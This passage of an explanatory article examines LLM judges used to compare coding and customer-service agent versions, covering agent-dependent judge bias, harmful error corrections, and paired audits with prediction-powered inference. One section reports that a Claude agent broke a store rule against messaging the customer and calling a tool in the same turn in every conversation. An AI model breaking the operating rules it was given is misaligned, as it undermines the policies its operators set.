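In eight of the eleven different decisions, the judge declared an improvement that the tests could not establish. In the other three, it missed an improvement that the tests had found. Five of the eight came from just two upgrades:

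- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a change to high reasoning effort and a newer scaffold altered the solve rate by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini reported a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol a gain of 9.6.
- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9. All three judges reported gains of 10 to 16 points and declared an improvement.

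The tests did not show these improvements were false, but in all eight cases a team relying on the judge would have been more confident than the test results justified. In six of the cases, the test estimate was positive but too uncertain to rule out no change. The two exceptions both concern the Sonnet upgrade.

### What the count of wrong decisions leaves out

Li simulated judges with the same overall skill whose errors depended on the task and the test result but not on the agent. They disagreed with the tests on about 33% of decisions, while the real judges disagreed on 11 of 60 (18.3%). This shows that agent-dependent error did not cause the real judges' disagreement.

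A judge with constant error rates understates every difference between two agents, so it often misses a real improvement. Li's judges, whose error rates varied by agent, tended to exaggerate the newer version's gains, by 2.8 points on average. This helped them detect real improvements but also led them to declare some that the tests could not confirm. Their mistakes were different in kind from those of a constant-error judge, but no more frequent.

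No judge reached a confident conclusion that contradicted the tests. In 11 of the 60 comparisons, the difference measured by the judge had the opposite sign to the difference measured by the tests, but the simulated judges reversed the sign slightly more often. However, none of the 20 new versions was clearly worse, so the study could not show whether a judge would approve a clear decline.

The size and direction of the distortions are therefore stronger evidence that a judge's error depends on the agent. The real judges produced a detectable distortion in 53% of comparisons, compared with about 1% for the simulated judges.

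The study also has limits as evidence. It is a preprint by one author. Li fixed the plan before requesting the main verdicts but kept it in a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify that the plan came first. The individual verdicts are not public either. Li also had substantial help from GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, with the design, code, analysis and writing. The judges saw only the issue and the patch, so the error rates may not apply to judges that read the repository or run code.

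### Correction in practice

Correcting with the old version's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of the 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any distortion by roughly three to five and also amplified sampling noise. In 35% of cases, the corrected solve rate fell below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set it to 0% or 100%.

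Part of the increase in error would occur even if the judges' errors did not depend on the agent. The correction multiplied the average error by 1.7 for the simulated judges and by 5.2 for the real ones. The increase also varies between judges. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did judge, the correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows the same failure outside software. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden index of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

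The same study shows that checking that the judge's Youden index is about the same for both models is not enough to avoid this problem. On mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference between the two indices included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still showed a clear deficit of 8.9 points for Gemma.

### Evidence from customer-service agents

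Two studies of customer-service agents help show which parts of these findings are general. In the benchmarks they use, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database. The reward depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 such agents. A judge's average scores ranked them in almost the same order as the reward did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' rewards differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the agent with the lower reward in 31% of pairs, and in less than 1% of the other pairs.

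This supports the view that a good overall ranking is little evidence that a judge orders close pairs correctly. It is weaker evidence that the judge's error rates depend on the agent, since a judge with constant error rates would also get close pairs wrong by chance. The reward itself is uncertain for such pairs, so the reference order may sometimes be wrong.

Bodhwani and colleagues did find one clear case in which the judge's ratings depended on the agent. On a seven-point scale, the gap between ratings of Claude agents and other agents was 0.75 points more favorable to Claude agents when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge than when GPT-5.5 was. A team that compares a Claude agent with another provider's agent should therefore not rely on a Claude judge alone.

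Averaging four judges did not reduce the 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise lowered the error rate to 14.8% of the pairs still ranked. In Li's tests, a majority vote of the three patch judges had an average comparison error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for a single judge, but averaging the three judges' probabilities lowered the error to 3.0.

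In Li's own experiment with two customer-service agents, the judge reversed the agents' ranking, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. No such reversal occurred on SWE-bench. On retail tasks, GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when measured by the reward, but 17.8 points better when judged by GPT-6 Sol, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

The likely cause is that Claude broke the store's rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. It did so in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. Breaking the rule doesn't affect the reward, but the judge was instructed to check whether the agent had followed the store's policy. The judge cited this rule in nearly a third of its 350 rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

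The judge applied a stricter definition of success than the reward did, so it was not necessarily wrong. A patch judge could reverse a comparison in the same way if it penalised a habit that the tests don't check for, such as leaving debugging files in the repository. Before comparing agents, a team has to decide whether such a habit should count and write the judge's instructions to match.

### A paired audit

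As a remedy, Li recommends labeling a random sample of tasks for both versions and using the judge only to make the estimate more precise. The judge first assesses both versions' patches for all *N* tasks. The team then draws *n* of these tasks at random and gets a reference label for each version's patch from tests or reviewers.

For each audited task, let *d* be the new version's label minus the old version's, with 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one. It is +1 if only the new version solved the task, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. Let *g* be the same difference in the judge's verdicts. The estimated gain is

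$$\hat{D} = \bar{d}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\left(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{audit}}\right)$$

where each bar is an average over the audited tasks or over all tasks. This is a version of prediction-powered inference, a method that combines a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions.

Suppose an audit labels 80 of 250 tasks, and the new version solves ten that the old one fails but fails six that the old one solves. By these labels, the gain is 4/80, or 5.0 points. The judge's verdicts give a gain of 7.5 points on the audited tasks and 6.4 points on all 250, so the audited tasks seem slightly more favourable to the new version than the rest. With *λ* = 0.2, the estimate is 5.0 + 0.2 × (6.4 − 7.5), or about 4.8 points.

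The judge's bias cancels because it affects both averages in the brackets. Since the audited tasks are a random sample, the bracketed term is zero on average, even if the judge strongly favours one version. The weight *λ* determines how much influence the judge has. PPI++, the tuned method, sets *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so an uninformative judge gets a weight near zero.

Li simulated such audits on the 20 pairs of versions. The table shows the results with 80 labelled tasks. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true difference over the 250 tasks.

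| Method | Average interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 14.9 points | 94.3% |
| Labels and judge, *λ* tuned | 14.2 points | 94.1% |
| Labels and judge, *λ* fixed at 1 | 19.8 points | not reported |
| Judge only | not reported | 80.0% |

The judge made the interval only about 5% narrower, and giving it full weight made the interval wider than with no judge. It adds so little because both versions solve mostly the same tasks, and only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. The median correlation between *d* and *g* was just 0.21. Concentrating the labels on tasks where the judge preferred one version did not help either, and the interval averaged 15.0 points wide.

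### How many tasks to label

An interval 14 points wide extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, so an audit of 80 tasks cannot confirm a gain of 2 or even 5 points. Li gives an approximate formula for the number of tasks needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *Δ* at the usual 5% significance level, it is

$$n \approx \left[\frac{1}{N} + \frac{\Delta^2}{7.85\,S^2(1-\rho^2)}\right]^{-1}$$

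Here *ρ* is the correlation between *d* and *g*, and *S*² is the variance of *d*, which is close to the share of tasks on which the versions' results differ. Suppose that share is 25% in a pool of 500 tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 305 labelled tasks without a judge and 299 with a judge for which *ρ* is 0.21. Detecting the 2-point gain in the first example takes about 454 labelled tasks without a judge, nearly the whole pool.

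These numbers apply only to the difference on those 500 tasks. A team usually cares about future tasks, and the 500 are only a sample of them. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 2-point gain on future tasks would take about 4,900 labelled tasks, so most benchmarks are too small to detect it, however good the judge is.

If reliable tests exist for every task, running them all without the judge is simpler. An audit is more useful when labels come from human reviewers or when running the tests is expensive. Any errors in the labels also carry over into the audit, such as when the tests tend to fail valid patches from one version.

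Ameur and colleagues also recommend random audits. In their tests with four partly simulated agents, a correction that used shared error rates never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts, and its largest average error for an agent was 24.5 points. Random audits kept the largest average error below 0.3 points. They have not yet tested the procedure with live judges on real agents.

Their simulations also show that a team can spoil an audit by adding labels until the result looks decisive and then stopping. When they checked ordinary 95% intervals after every new case, up to 3,000 cases, only 53.5% of runs had intervals that all contained the true value. A team can avoid this problem by fixing the number of labels in advance or by using a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that remains valid under repeated checking.

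Another mistake is to treat tasks from the same repository as independent. In a simulation of eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each, this led to a false claim of a difference in 18.8% of trials. Treating each repository as a single unit reduced the rate to 3.5%.
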